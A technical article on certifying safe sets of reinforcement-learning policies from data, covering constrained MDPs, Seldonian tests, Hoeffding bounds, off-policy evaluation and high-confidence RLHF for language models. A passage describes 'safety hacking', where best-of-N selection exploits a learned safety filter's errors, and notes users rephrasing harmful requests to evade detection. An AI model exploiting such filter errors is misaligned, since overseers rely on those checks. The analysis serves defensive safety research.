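# Computing a safe set of policies from data in reinforcement learning

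## What a safe set of policies is and why it is usually assumed

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent repeatedly observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, adjusting how it chooses so as to collect more reward over time. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some measure of harm, such as collisions, overdoses or burnt-out motors, under a limit. Many of its methods start from a set of policies (rules for choosing actions), or at least a single policy, already known to be safe. The learning algorithm then searches within the set, or falls back on the known safe policy when it is uncertain whether another policy is safe. Much of this literature leaves the engineer to supply the set, and computing one from data is a statistical problem in its own right.

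### Policies, costs and the true safe set

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as a warehouse robot's position, its speed and the locations of people nearby. A policy, written π, gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. When the agent follows a policy, the environment moves to a new state after each action, and the resulting sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory. Both the policy and the environment can be random, so one policy can produce many trajectories. Its expected return J(π) is the average total reward over these trajectories, usually with later rewards multiplied by increasing powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

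The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), whose theory Eitan Altman set out in 1999, keeps a second account beside the reward. Each step also incurs a cost c(s, a), and the expected cost of a policy is

J_c(π) = E_π [ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ].

The agent's task is to maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d, where d is the cost limit. The policies that respect the limit make up the true safe set:

Π_safe = {π : J_c(π) ≤ d}.

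When there are several kinds of harm, each has its own cost function and limit, and a safe policy stays within all the limits. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) calls the set of such policies the feasible policy set and assumes that it is not empty. The name "true safe set" comes from *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The set is "true" because membership depends on the real environment, not on what anyone knows about it.

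For example, a robot might choose on each trip between a slow route, which ends in a collision 2% of the time, and a fast route, which ends in one 20% of the time. A collision has a cost of 1 and any other outcome has a cost of 0, so the expected cost is the probability of a collision. The limit on this cost is 5%. A policy is a single number p, the probability of choosing the fast route, and its expected cost is 0.02 + 0.18p. This is within the limit exactly when p ≤ 1/6, so the true safe set is the interval from 0 to 1/6. If a slow trip has a reward of 1 and a fast trip has a reward of 3, the expected return is 1 + 2p, so the best safe policy takes the fast route one time in six. This policy randomises, as Altman's theory allows for in general. It is also at the edge of the safe set, where a small error in estimating the collision rates would make it unsafe.

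A limit on expected cost allows a bad trip if enough good trips balance it. Kushwaha and colleagues list other requirements: a limit that must hold at every step, a cap on the probability of ever reaching a failure state, or a limit on conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst few per cent of outcomes. The cap on failure fits the CMDP directly, since with a cost of 1 for entering a failure state, J_c is approximately the probability of failure (discounting makes it inexact). *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) works out how the common formulations relate mathematically. A set that is safe under one formulation may contain policies that are unsafe under another.

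### Four ways of writing the set down

An algorithm needs a finite description of all the policies that respect the limit before it can search them. The simplest description is a list of safe policies, such as twelve specific controllers.

When a policy has adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, a safe set can be a region of parameter space containing infinitely many policies. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) build a box around the weights of a policy that is already safe. Each weight may move up or down by a computed amount, and every policy inside the box passes their safety test. They then retrain the policy for a new task and clip the weights back into the box after each update.

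Another form lists the allowed actions in each state. A policy belongs to the set if it never picks an action outside the list. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) uses this form. Its "feasible zone" is a collection of state-action pairs from which the agent can always continue without breaking a constraint. Shields, which are rules that block dangerous actions whatever policy proposes them, also use this form because lists of allowed actions are easy to enforce while a machine is running. But lists handle a limit on total cost crudely. In the robot example, a list can either forbid the fast route, which leaves only p = 0, or permit it, which lets in every p up to 1. It cannot allow the fast route on at most one trip in six. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues,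 2025) makes a similar point with a drone, which can tolerate a short burst of high energy use but not a flat battery.

The remaining form describes policies by their average behaviour. Lindner and colleagues assign each state-action pair a vector of features, which for a car might include its speed and its distance from other traffic, and sum these vectors along a trajectory with the usual discounting. The expected total, f(π), is a point, and a set of policies becomes a region. If each cost is a weighted sum of the features, the true safe set is convex, so a policy is safe if its expected features lie on the line between those of two safe policies. The robot's interval from 0 to 1/6 is the one-dimensional case. When there are finitely many states and actions, any cost can be written as a weighted sum by using one feature per state-action pair, and f(π) then gives the expected discounted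 number of visits to each pair.

### Why a safe state is not enough

Harm can become certain well before it happens, so it is not enough to define safe policies by listing the states in which nothing has gone wrong and requiring the policy to stay among them. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second needs 25 metres to stop. If the car is 20 metres from a wall, no policy can prevent a crash, even though the car has not hit anything yet.

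*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) distinguishes two sets of states. The safe set contains the states that satisfy every constraint now. The feasible set for a policy π contains the states from which π will, with probability one, satisfy every constraint forever, so it changes with the policy. In emergency braking, one of the paper's test problems, a car thirty metres from a wall stops in time under a policy that brakes at once but hits the wall under one that waits a second first. Harm is unavoidable only from states outside every policy's feasible set.

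A related problem arises when the agent has to travel to learn. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) uses the example of a rover on Mars. Level ground is useful to the rover only if it can get there and leave safely, so the algorithm certifies a new state only if the rover can reach it from the states already certified and get back.

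The safety of an action depends on everything that may follow from it, so judging it requires knowing how the environment behaves. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, observe that the set of actions that are safe in the long term can sometimes be computed explicitly by reachability analysis (tracing every state the system could get into), but that this can be prohibitively difficult in general. This is one reason authors so often assume the set is given.

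### Papers that start from a safe set

Gros and colleagues begin with the words "Assuming that a safe set 𝕊 is available" and study what happens when a controller replaces each unsafe action with the nearest action in the set. They find that this replacement generally spoils Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action, because the nearest safe action is not always the best safe action. Their analysis does not depend on how the set was obtained.

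A year earlier, Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients*, had assumed a set of safe actions for each state and written, "The construction of the safe set is not the object of this paper." They repeat the sentence in the second part of the work. They do outline a method, which starts from a state and an action and computes every state that could come next, then every state that could follow under a fixed backup policy, and so on. The action is safe if all of these states satisfy the constraints. This method needs a bound on how far the real system can deviate from the model's predictions. Where only data can supply that bound, they require it to cover every prediction error in the observed transitions. They describe parameters that meet this condition as safe with respect to the transitions observed so far. The next transition may still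 fall outside the bound, and the condition alone does not give the probability of that happening.

Other authors design the set. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, work with a quadcopter whose equations of motion they know. They select a finite library of feedback controllers, each of which keeps the aircraft inside a prescribed region around its planned path to the hover point. The learning algorithm only picks which controller to use at each moment. They conclude that every policy over the library is safe, both during and after training. The proof is weaker than this conclusion because it gives each controller its own region that the aircraft will not leave, while a policy that switches between controllers needs one region that all of them preserve. Even if the proof established such a region, the safety guarantee would come from the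 equations of motion, not from flight data.

Work on learning during real operation tends to assume less, often a single safe policy or a small safe starting region. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) assumes a cautious policy that meets the cost limit under every model the agent initially considers plausible. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) assumes that at least one policy stays below the limit by a fixed margin under every model within a known error bound, and calls safety without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed". Both papers suggest getting this prior knowledge from an existing dataset or a simulator, which is reasonable but still requires an assumption about how wrong the dataset or simulator can be.

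A safe starting point is hard to do without because an agent needs data to certify that anything is safe. Murali and colleagues note that an agent with no measurements cannot certify any state, so nothing would constrain its first action. Kitamura and colleagues describe the same obstacle for policies. Their algorithm looks for the most promising policy among those that meet the safety requirement even on a pessimistic reading of the data. Early on, when data are few, there may be no such policy. The algorithm therefore collects data by running a policy known to be strictly safe until its estimate of that policy's safety is precise enough. Kitamura and colleagues prove that, in the simplest version of the problem, the number of rounds spent this way grows far more slowly than the total number of rounds.

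### What a certified set promises

A certified set is a set of policies, computed from data, which lies wholly inside the true safe set with a stated probability. If Ĉ is the computed set and δ the failure probability, the requirement is

Pr(Ĉ ⊆ Π_safe) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over the random draw of the data. Once the data are collected, Ĉ either contains an unsafe policy or does not, and δ limits how often it would contain one if the procedure were repeated many times on new data.

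Suppose the robot's owner does not know the collision rates but has trial data showing that they are at most 4% of trips on the slow route and 30% on the fast route, with 95% confidence that both bounds hold. The expected cost is then at most 0.04 + 0.26p, which stays under 5% for p up to about 0.038. The interval from 0 to 0.038 is therefore a certified set with δ = 0.05, though it covers less than a quarter of the true safe set.

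Papers in this field use "safe" for at least three different guarantees. The weakest is that the single policy the procedure recommends respects the limit with probability at least 1 − δ. A guarantee for a whole set is stronger, because the user can choose any member for any reason and still be covered. Suppose a team has 100 candidate policies, all of them unsafe. If it tests one policy chosen in advance, the test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing it. If it tests all 100, about five will pass, and if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes exceeds 99%. *Learn then Test* (2021) gives a procedure for this situation. It starts from the hypothesis that each candidate setting of a prediction algorithm is too risky, and it bounds the probability of wrongly rejecting even one of these hypotheses.

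A guarantee of safety throughout learning covers every policy the agent tries, including those it later discards. Vignola and colleagues require J_c(π_n) ≤ d in every episode n, and point out that many CMDP algorithms ensure safety only after they converge and may break the limit before then. A certified set provides this guarantee if learning stays inside the set from the first trial. It does not protect the earlier trials that produced the data, which may have included many crashes. An algorithm can also be safe throughout learning even if some of the policies it computes are unsafe. Wendl and colleagues let a new policy act only until the cost so far, plus a pessimistic forecast of the cost to come, reaches the limit, and then hand control to the cautious policy. The combination meets the limit, but the new policy might not if run alone.

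Some authors also use "safe" to mean that a new policy is no worse than the old one, which differs from respecting a cost limit. Suppose the limit is harm on 5% of trips. A new policy that causes harm on 9% of trips is unsafe even if the old one caused harm on 10%, and a new policy that causes harm on 4% is within the limit even if the old one caused harm on only 1%. "No worse" also often refers to reward rather than harm. Being no worse than the old policy guarantees that the new one respects the limit only when the old policy is known to respect it and the comparison is about cost. Anisimov and colleagues describe their retrained policy as at least as safe as the original on the original task. They can also call it safe in absolute terms because the original must first pass an absolute test.

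### Two ways to be wrong

A computed set can include an unsafe policy or leave out a safe one. The definition of a certified set limits only the first error, so an empty set satisfies it. Some procedures do return an empty set, as the algorithm of Anisimov and colleagues does when the original policy falls short of the safety threshold.

Designers accept that some safe policies will be excluded because admitting an unsafe policy may put someone in hospital, while excluding a safe one loses reward that more data may later recover. Often the data are also insufficient to avoid such exclusions. Lindner and colleagues compute a set from demonstrations by drivers or other experts and prove that, for any policy outside it, there are cost functions that fit all the demonstrations and make that policy unsafe. Some of the excluded policies may in fact be safe, but nobody could tell which without further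 assumptions.

Yang and colleagues call an overly small safe zone practically meaningless, because a policy confined to it cannot accomplish any task. A small zone can also be hard to enlarge. An agent that must stay safe can gather data only inside its zone, so it can add an action from outside only if those data generalize to actions it has never tried.

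## Testing one new policy on data held back for the purpose

The smallest useful certified set contains a single new policy. A team can train that policy by any method, provided it keeps some data out of training and later uses that data to check the policy's cost. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) turned this check into a general method. It calls an algorithm Seldonian if the probability that it returns an unsafe solution is at most δ, where the user chooses both δ and the definition of "unsafe". The name comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels who reasons with probabilities.

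### The Seldonian procedure

A typical Seldonian algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the data at random into candidate data and safety data.
2. Use the candidate data to choose one policy, the candidate.
3. Use the safety data to compute an upper bound U on the candidate's expected cost. The bound must hold with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. If U is at or below the cost limit d, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

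The algorithm makes a dangerous mistake only if the candidate's true expected cost is above d but U is at or below d. In that case U is below the true cost, which happens with probability at most δ. This argument holds for any candidate, so poor training in step 2 makes the algorithm less useful without making it less safe. A good selection step takes the test into account and may accept less reward for a policy that is more likely to pass.

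"No Solution Found" counts as safe because the user can keep the policy already running. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the framework may not work where no such policy exists and the user must still act. The procedure therefore needs a reference policy to fall back on, and it cannot show that this policy is safe unless someone tests it too.

The failure probability δ limits how often the procedure returns an unsafe policy, counted over all runs, including those that return nothing, so a large fraction of the returned policies can still be unsafe. If training is so bad that every candidate is unsafe, δ = 0.05 still allows up to 50 runs in 1,000 to return a policy, and all of those policies will be unsafe.

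### The Hoeffding bound

Step 3 requires a bound on the true mean, calculated from a sample average. The simplest way to get one is Hoeffding's inequality (1963). Suppose the safety data are n independent trajectories produced by the candidate, with total costs X₁, …, Xₙ between 0 and 1. Let μ be the true expected cost and X̄ the sample average. The danger is that X̄ falls well below μ by chance.

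For any λ > 0, the average falls short by t or more exactly when exp(λ Σ(μ − Xᵢ)) is at least exp(λnt). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. Since the trajectories are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means:

Pr(X̄ ≤ μ − t) ≤ exp(−λnt) · Π E[exp(λ(μ − Xᵢ))].

Each μ − Xᵢ has mean zero and varies over an interval of length 1. Hoeffding proved that each factor in the product is then at most exp(λ²/8), so the whole right-hand side is at most exp(−λnt + nλ²/8). The best choice is λ = 4t, which gives exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the bound:

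U = X̄ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With 1,000 trajectories, an average cost of 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the added margin is √(3.00/2000) ≈ 0.039. The bound is about 0.089, so the candidate passes a limit of 0.10. With only 100 trajectories, the margin would be 0.122 and the same candidate would fail. The margin is proportional to 1/√n, so certifying a candidate close to the limit takes many more trajectories. At an average cost of 0.05, a limit of 0.10 takes about 600 trajectories and a limit of 0.06 takes about 15,000.

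If the cost is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, the limit is a probability, distinct from δ. *SMC-ES* (2026), a method for synthesising controllers, uses ε for the largest allowed chance that the returned policy violates a safety constraint, or earns less than a declared reward, in a random scenario. This limit holds with confidence at least 1 − δ.

Hoeffding's inequality requires more data than necessary when harm is rare. A policy that causes harm on 1% of trajectories has slightly less than a 5% chance of completing 299 trajectories without harm. So 299 harmless trajectories are enough to certify a 1% limit at δ = 0.05, while Hoeffding's inequality would require about 15,000.

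### Why the safety data serve only once

The bound assumes that nobody used the safety data to choose the candidate. Suppose a candidate fails, and an engineer adjusts the training and tests the next candidate on the same 1,000 trajectories. If she repeats this until a candidate passes, that candidate may be safe, or it may just happen to look good on those trajectories. Thomas and colleagues show that an algorithm that picks freely among all the policies that look safe on one dataset can return an unsafe one with a probability as high as δ times the number of policies.

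In *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (2022), Radi, Hanna and colleagues alternate between training and testing and draw new trajectories for each test. This prevents the policy from adapting to the test data, but each test gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass. The engineer can keep the total chance of a wrong pass below 5% by allowing the first test an error of 2.5%, the second 1.25% and so on, halving each time. The Hoeffding margin grows slowly as the allowed error δ shrinks, because it depends on δ only through a logarithm. On 1,000 new trajectories, the tenth test would have a margin of 0.070, compared with 0.039 for a single test at 5%. Another option is to fix a list of candidates in advance and test them all together with a stricter bound for each.

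### Data logged by another policy

The safety data described so far come from running the candidate policy many times before it has been tested. That may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a hospital ward. High-confidence off-policy evaluation avoids running the candidate by bounding its performance from data collected by running a different policy.

The usual tool is importance weighting. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. If π is the candidate and b the policy that logged the data, the environment's part is the same under both and cancels in the ratio:

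w = Π_t π(a_t|s_t) / b(a_t|s_t).

Multiplying each logged trajectory's cost by w and averaging gives an unbiased estimate of the candidate's expected cost, without any model of the environment.

In the warehouse example, the robot has collisions on 2% of slow trips and 20% of fast ones. Its logs come from a policy that took the fast route half the time, and the candidate would take it on one trip in ten. Each logged fast trip therefore gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each slow trip a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted cost averages 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.02 = 0.038, which is the candidate's true expected cost. But the weighted costs range up to 1.8 instead of 1, so the Hoeffding margin is 1.8 times as wide. If the sample average is 0.038, certifying the candidate against the 5% limit takes about 10,400 trips run with the candidate or about 33,700 trips from the logs.

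The logging policy must also have some chance of taking every action that the candidate might take. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) state this condition in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* for online advertising, where the reward is a click. If the logs lack one of the candidate's actions, the estimate leaves out the clicks that action would have earned, so it is too low and errs on the side of caution. When the estimate is of costs, the same gap is dangerous because the estimate leaves out the harm the action would have done.

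Over long horizons, the weights can span too wide a range for Hoeffding's inequality to be practical. Suppose the logging policy chose between two actions with equal probability at every step, while the candidate chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The ratio at each step is 1.2 or 0.8. A 50-step trajectory in which every action is the candidate's preferred one has a weight of 1.2⁵⁰, about 9,100, and one with 25 of each action has a weight of 0.36. The bound depends on the whole range of the weights, so a margin of 0.05 would take about 50 billion trajectories instead of 600.

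Bounds that use the observed variance do much better in this example because the extreme weights almost never occur, but they do not help when the policies differ more. If the candidate always takes the first action, only one logged trajectory in 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) agrees with it at every step, and the rest get a weight of zero. Theocharous and colleagues mostly weight each reward by just the ratios up to the step where it occurs. This reduces the variance and keeps the estimate unbiased, but rewards late in a trajectory are still multiplied by many ratios.

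Radi and colleagues tested the alternatives on MountainCar, a standard task where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They collected data from a partly trained policy that acted at random 30% of the time. In each round they drew 300 trajectories, trained on 20 and used the rest to check, at 95% confidence, whether the new policy earned more reward than the old one. Two of their three training methods produced better policies, but a version of importance weighting that divides by the sum of the weights never detected the improvement. Two other estimators did, in one case by the fourth round. One fits a model of the environment and simulates the new policy in it, and the other combines such a model with importance weights that correct its errors. Using a model weakens the guarantee, because resampling the data shows how much the estimate varies by chance but not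 whether the model has the wrong form.

Many authors also replace Hoeffding's inequality with tighter, approximate bounds. Student's t-test treats the sample average as normally distributed, which is nearly true for large samples. The bootstrap resamples the data to estimate how much the average varies. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian. Theocharous and colleagues compared the methods by computing 95% lower bounds on the mean of a skewed distribution chosen to resemble importance-weighted rewards. In 100,000 trials, a bound with no approximations never exceeded the true mean. The t-test was overcautious on small samples and approached the permitted 5% error rate on large ones, while the bootstrap stayed near 5% at all sample sizes.

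These results concern lower bounds on reward, but a safety test needs an upper bound on cost. The same skew makes the t-test too optimistic for that bound, because a small sample often misses the rare trajectories with very high cost. For example, a policy that causes harm on 0.2% of trajectories has a 13.5% chance of causing none in 1,000. The sample average and standard deviation are then both zero, so the t-test's upper bound is also zero and the policy passes any limit. If the limit is 0.1%, the test therefore wrongly passes this policy 13.5% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

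### Insulin doses for a simulated patient

Thomas and colleagues' main demonstration in reinforcement learning was a calculator that tells a person with type 1 diabetes how much insulin to inject before a meal. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, and too much can push it dangerously low. They used a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials. The dose was

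(blood sugar − 108) / CF + carbohydrates / CR,

where 108 mg/dL is the target blood sugar, and CF and CR are two numbers that have to be tuned for each patient.

A hypothetical physician proposed ranges of 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF. On each simulated day, the patient ate three meals of random size at random times and used values of CR and CF drawn at random from these ranges. The algorithm considered 27 narrower pairs of ranges, each covering a quarter of the original area. It could recommend a pair only if it established with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) that low blood sugar would be no more common than under the physician's ranges. Among the pairs that passed, it chose the one with the best predicted overall blood sugar control.

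This design avoids long products of ratios. One random draw fixes the settings for the whole day, so each day has a single weight however many doses it includes. In effect, the algorithm evaluates each narrower range using the days whose settings fell inside it. To reduce noise, the researchers also used predictions from a similar but not identical simulated patient.

Over 200 trials, the algorithm sometimes recommended a change after one month of data, often did so by about 75 days, and always did with five months. It never recommended a change that made low blood sugar more common. A similar algorithm without the constraint often did, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar. That algorithm also needed about 75 days of data before its harmful recommendations fell to 5%, so the guarantee caused little delay in this problem. In 32 further trials, the researchers constrained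 time with high blood sugar instead. All 27 options would have either broken this constraint or worsened overall control, and the algorithm returned "No Solution Found" every time.

The study, often cited for the Seldonian idea, did not use the split described above. Because there were only 27 candidates, the researchers tested all of them on the full dataset and made each bound strict enough for all the bounds to hold at once. They also used the t-test, so the algorithm was quasi-Seldonian. Its guarantee was only of the "no worse" kind, meaning that low blood sugar would not become more prevalent than under the physician's range, which included settings that often caused it. The patient had to use some of those settings to produce the data.

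The constraint also protected the patient only from low blood sugar, and the time the patient spent with high blood sugar often went up. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the work, stresses that the user only has to recognise a bad outcome in the records, not know which settings are dangerous. But someone still has to think of every kind of bad outcome that matters.

### High-confidence training of language models

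*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the four-step procedure to language models. Here the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and each trajectory has one step. The test can score the candidate's own responses to held-back prompts, so it needs no importance weights.

Chittepu and colleagues start from Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that trains a reward model to score helpfulness and a cost model to score harmfulness, both on people's comparisons between pairs of responses. Safe RLHF then trains the language model to earn a high reward while keeping its average cost at or below zero, but it doesn't guarantee that the cost will stay within that limit. Their version, HC-RLHF, makes the constraint stricter during training by adding a multiple of the standard deviation of the costs to their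 average. This leaves room for the margin that the safety test will add. They then run a t-test on the trained model at δ = 0.1, using 4,000 held-back prompts.

They trained three small open models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. When the cost model classed the responses from both methods as safe, the reward model preferred the HC-RLHF response 70.2% of the time for Llama 3.2-3B and 92.2% for Qwen2.5-3B. For all three models, between 97% and 99% of responses counted as safe. The researchers also asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to compare the two methods on 100 new prompts:

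| Model | Criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

The leads in helpfulness are clear. With only 100 prompts, the leads in harmlessness are close to what chance could produce.

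One experiment checked the guarantee by running the whole procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, with 1,000 resampled training examples each time. None of the 30 models was unsafe according to the cost model's scores on a large separate dataset. If the runs were independent, this would be just enough to conclude, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 10%. But every candidate passed its safety test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

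In a second experiment, on Llama 3.2-3B, Chittepu and colleagues lowered the cost limit in stages from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF produced a model within the limit at all five settings, while Safe RLHF's models exceeded the two strictest limits, −9 and −12. They ran each setting only once, so the results suggest that the stricter training helps but are too few to estimate a failure rate.

### Errors in a learned cost model

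The insulin study calculated the cost from blood sugar readings. In HC-RLHF the cost comes from another neural network, and the theorem bounds the average score that this network gives. If the network regularly scores some harmful responses as harmless, it will do so on the held-back prompts too. Using more prompts narrows the margin around the average but doesn't correct those scores.

Even the zero point of the scale is uncertain. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on which of two responses to the same prompt is more harmful, so the training constrains only the difference between their scores. Adding 5 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well but could turn a pass into a failure. Safe RLHF included extra training terms that push the scores of harmful responses up and those of harmless ones down, which helps fix the zero point, but Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out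 of HC-RLHF.

Optimisation can make a safety model's errors matter more. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a system that samples N responses, discards those that a learned safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining response with the highest learned reward. "Safety hacking" occurs when the returned response is unsafe despite passing the filter. The risk depends on how often the filter wrongly accepts responses and how highly the reward model scores them.

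Suppose 1% of all sampled responses are unsafe, pass the filter and get a higher reward score than any safe response. The system returns an unsafe response whenever its sample of N responses includes at least one of these, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ᴺ. This probability is 1% for a single response, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. More generally, Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability tends to 1 as N grows if, among the responses that pass, the unsafe ones are sufficiently more likely than the safe ones to get extreme reward scores. This can happen even when the average errors of both learned models are tiny.

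They then measured the effect on 714 prompts from collections of harmful requests, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate responses and Llama Guard 3 to filter them. They used a separate classifier's labels as ground truth for which responses were unsafe. With one reward model, the share of unsafe responses among those returned rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With a different reward model but the same responses and filter, it fell to 6.8%. At N = 256, prompts for which only unsafe responses had passed the filter contributed 1.6 percentage points to the share in both cases. The difference between the two results came from how the reward models ranked safe responses relative to unsafe ones.

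The theorem covers only selection among independent samples, whereas HC-RLHF trains a model. Still, HC-RLHF also searches for high reward among behaviours that a learned cost model scores as acceptable, and its safety test relies on the same cost model. If training produces a type of harmful response that gets a high reward and a low cost, the test will not detect it.

Wachi and colleagues discuss three remedies. The first is a better filter, which lets fewer unsafe responses through. The second is a reward model that ranks safe responses above unsafe ones. Selection can then reduce the risk, as it did with their second reward model up to N = 256, though this result does not guarantee the same at larger N. The third is to limit how strongly the system favours high-reward responses. Their measure of this is the average squared importance weight of the final choice relative to a random response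 that passed the filter, which is 1 when the system ignores the reward. If 1% of passing responses are unsafe and this measure is at most 2, the chance of returning an unsafe response is at most about 11% for any N. The limit cannot remove unsafe responses that the filter has accepted. In the experiment with the second reward model, a method based on this limit returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain selection.

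A more direct answer is to use the learned cost model only for training and have people judge the held-back responses. The four-step procedure allows this because its guarantee does not depend on how the candidate policy was chosen. By the Hoeffding calculation above, a policy whose responses are harmful 5% of the time needs about 600 judgements to pass a 10% limit. The guarantee then applies to harm as the judges see it, so it depends on the quality of their judgement.

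With any scoring method, the test relies on the assumption that future prompts will resemble the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection, or that requests that were rare in training may become common. Whoever runs the test then needs a new one, or a way to make the policy more cautious. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate a policy that somebody else has trained. The paper's own method, based on conformal calibration, is meant to do this.

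## Certifying many policies at once

A team that trains with several random seeds, reward functions or settings ends up with many candidate policies. It would like to keep all the safe ones and choose among them later. The Seldonian test cannot certify them all, because it covers only a single candidate chosen before anyone looks at the safety data.

### Why separate tests do not add up

Suppose the team tests 1,000 candidate policies, each at 95% confidence. Of these, 800 are so far below the cost limit that they pass any reasonable test. The other 200 are just over the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. About 810 policies pass, of which about ten are unsafe, so the 95% confidence for each test does not apply to the list as a whole.

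A policy drawn at random from this list would still be safe almost 99% of the time. But the team will want the policy with the highest reward, and faster policies often earn more reward and carry more risk, like the warehouse robot's fast route. If the ten unsafe policies are also the fastest and earn the most reward, the team will pick one of them.

Picking the policy with the lowest measured cost has a different problem, because the lowest of many noisy averages is usually low partly by luck. If 1,000 policies all have a true cost of 10% and the team runs 1,000 trials of each, the lowest average will typically be about 7%.

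### One hypothesis per policy

*Learn then Test* solves this problem with methods that statisticians developed for running many tests at once. Its examples are settings of prediction algorithms, such as how confident an image classifier must be before it reports an object. The same procedure works for a list of policies π₁, …, π_N:

1. For each policy, state the null hypothesis that it is unsafe, J_c(π_j) > d.
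2. Compute a valid p-value p_j for each hypothesis. "Valid" means that if the policy is unsafe, the chance of getting a p-value of u or less is at most u, for every u between 0 and 1.
3. Reject hypotheses by a rule that keeps the chance of even one false rejection at or below δ. The policies whose hypotheses the rule rejects form the set Ĉ.

Ĉ is then a certified set, and the user may choose any policy in it, even by comparing rewards on the data used to certify the policies.

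Hoeffding's inequality supplies a valid p-value. If the average cost X̄_j over n trials is below the limit, then

p_j = exp(−2n(d − X̄_j)²),

and otherwise p_j = 1. A policy whose average cost is 0.05 below the limit after 1,000 trials has a p-value of 0.0067. When there are several cost limits, the method uses the largest of the policy's p-values. An unsafe policy breaks at least one limit, and the p-value for that limit is rarely small, so the largest one is rarely small either. Extra limits therefore need no further correction.

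The simplest rule for step 3 is the Bonferroni correction, which rejects a hypothesis only if its p-value is at most δ/N. Each unsafe policy then has at most a δ/N chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is at most δ. At δ = 0.05, the policy with a p-value of 0.0067 would pass as one of seven candidates but not as one of eight.

### What more policies cost

Setting the Hoeffding p-value equal to δ/N gives the number of trials that each policy needs:

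n = ln(N/δ) / (2(d − X̄)²).

For policies with an average cost 0.05 below the limit and δ = 0.05, the numbers are:

| Policies | Trials for each | Total if each needs its own trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 1,981 | about 2 million |
| 1,000,000 | about 3,362 | about 3.4 billion |

The number of trials per policy grows only with the logarithm of N, the number of policies, so a million policies need less than six times as many trials each as a single policy does. The obstacle is the total number of trials, because policies in reinforcement learning usually need separate ones. A policy's actions change what happens next, so a trip on the slow route does not show what would have happened on the fast one.

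Candidates can share trials if they differ only in how they respond to events that would have happened anyway. *Learn then Test* checks 1,001 thresholds for an image classifier on the same 4,000 photographs, since the threshold doesn't change what a photograph contains. Similarly, if a robot stops and calls for help when its estimate of danger crosses a threshold, an engineer can use trips recorded without any stops to work out whether each threshold would have stopped the robot before a collision, provided that stopping is itself safe.

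Language models can share test prompts, but each model has to generate its own responses and someone has to judge them. With importance weights, logs of another policy's behaviour can be used to test many candidates, but the margins are wider and the method only works for actions that the logs contain. Sharing prompts or logs makes the tests' errors correlated, but the Bonferroni argument still holds because it only adds up probabilities.

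### Testing in a chosen order

Fixed-sequence testing tests each policy at the full δ instead of dividing δ among them. Before seeing the test data, the team orders the candidates, normally from most to least cautious. It then tests them in that order and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify an unsafe policy only if the first unsafe policy in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. Any order fixed in advance is valid, but a poor one can leave safe policies uncertified, because one early failure excludes every policy after it.

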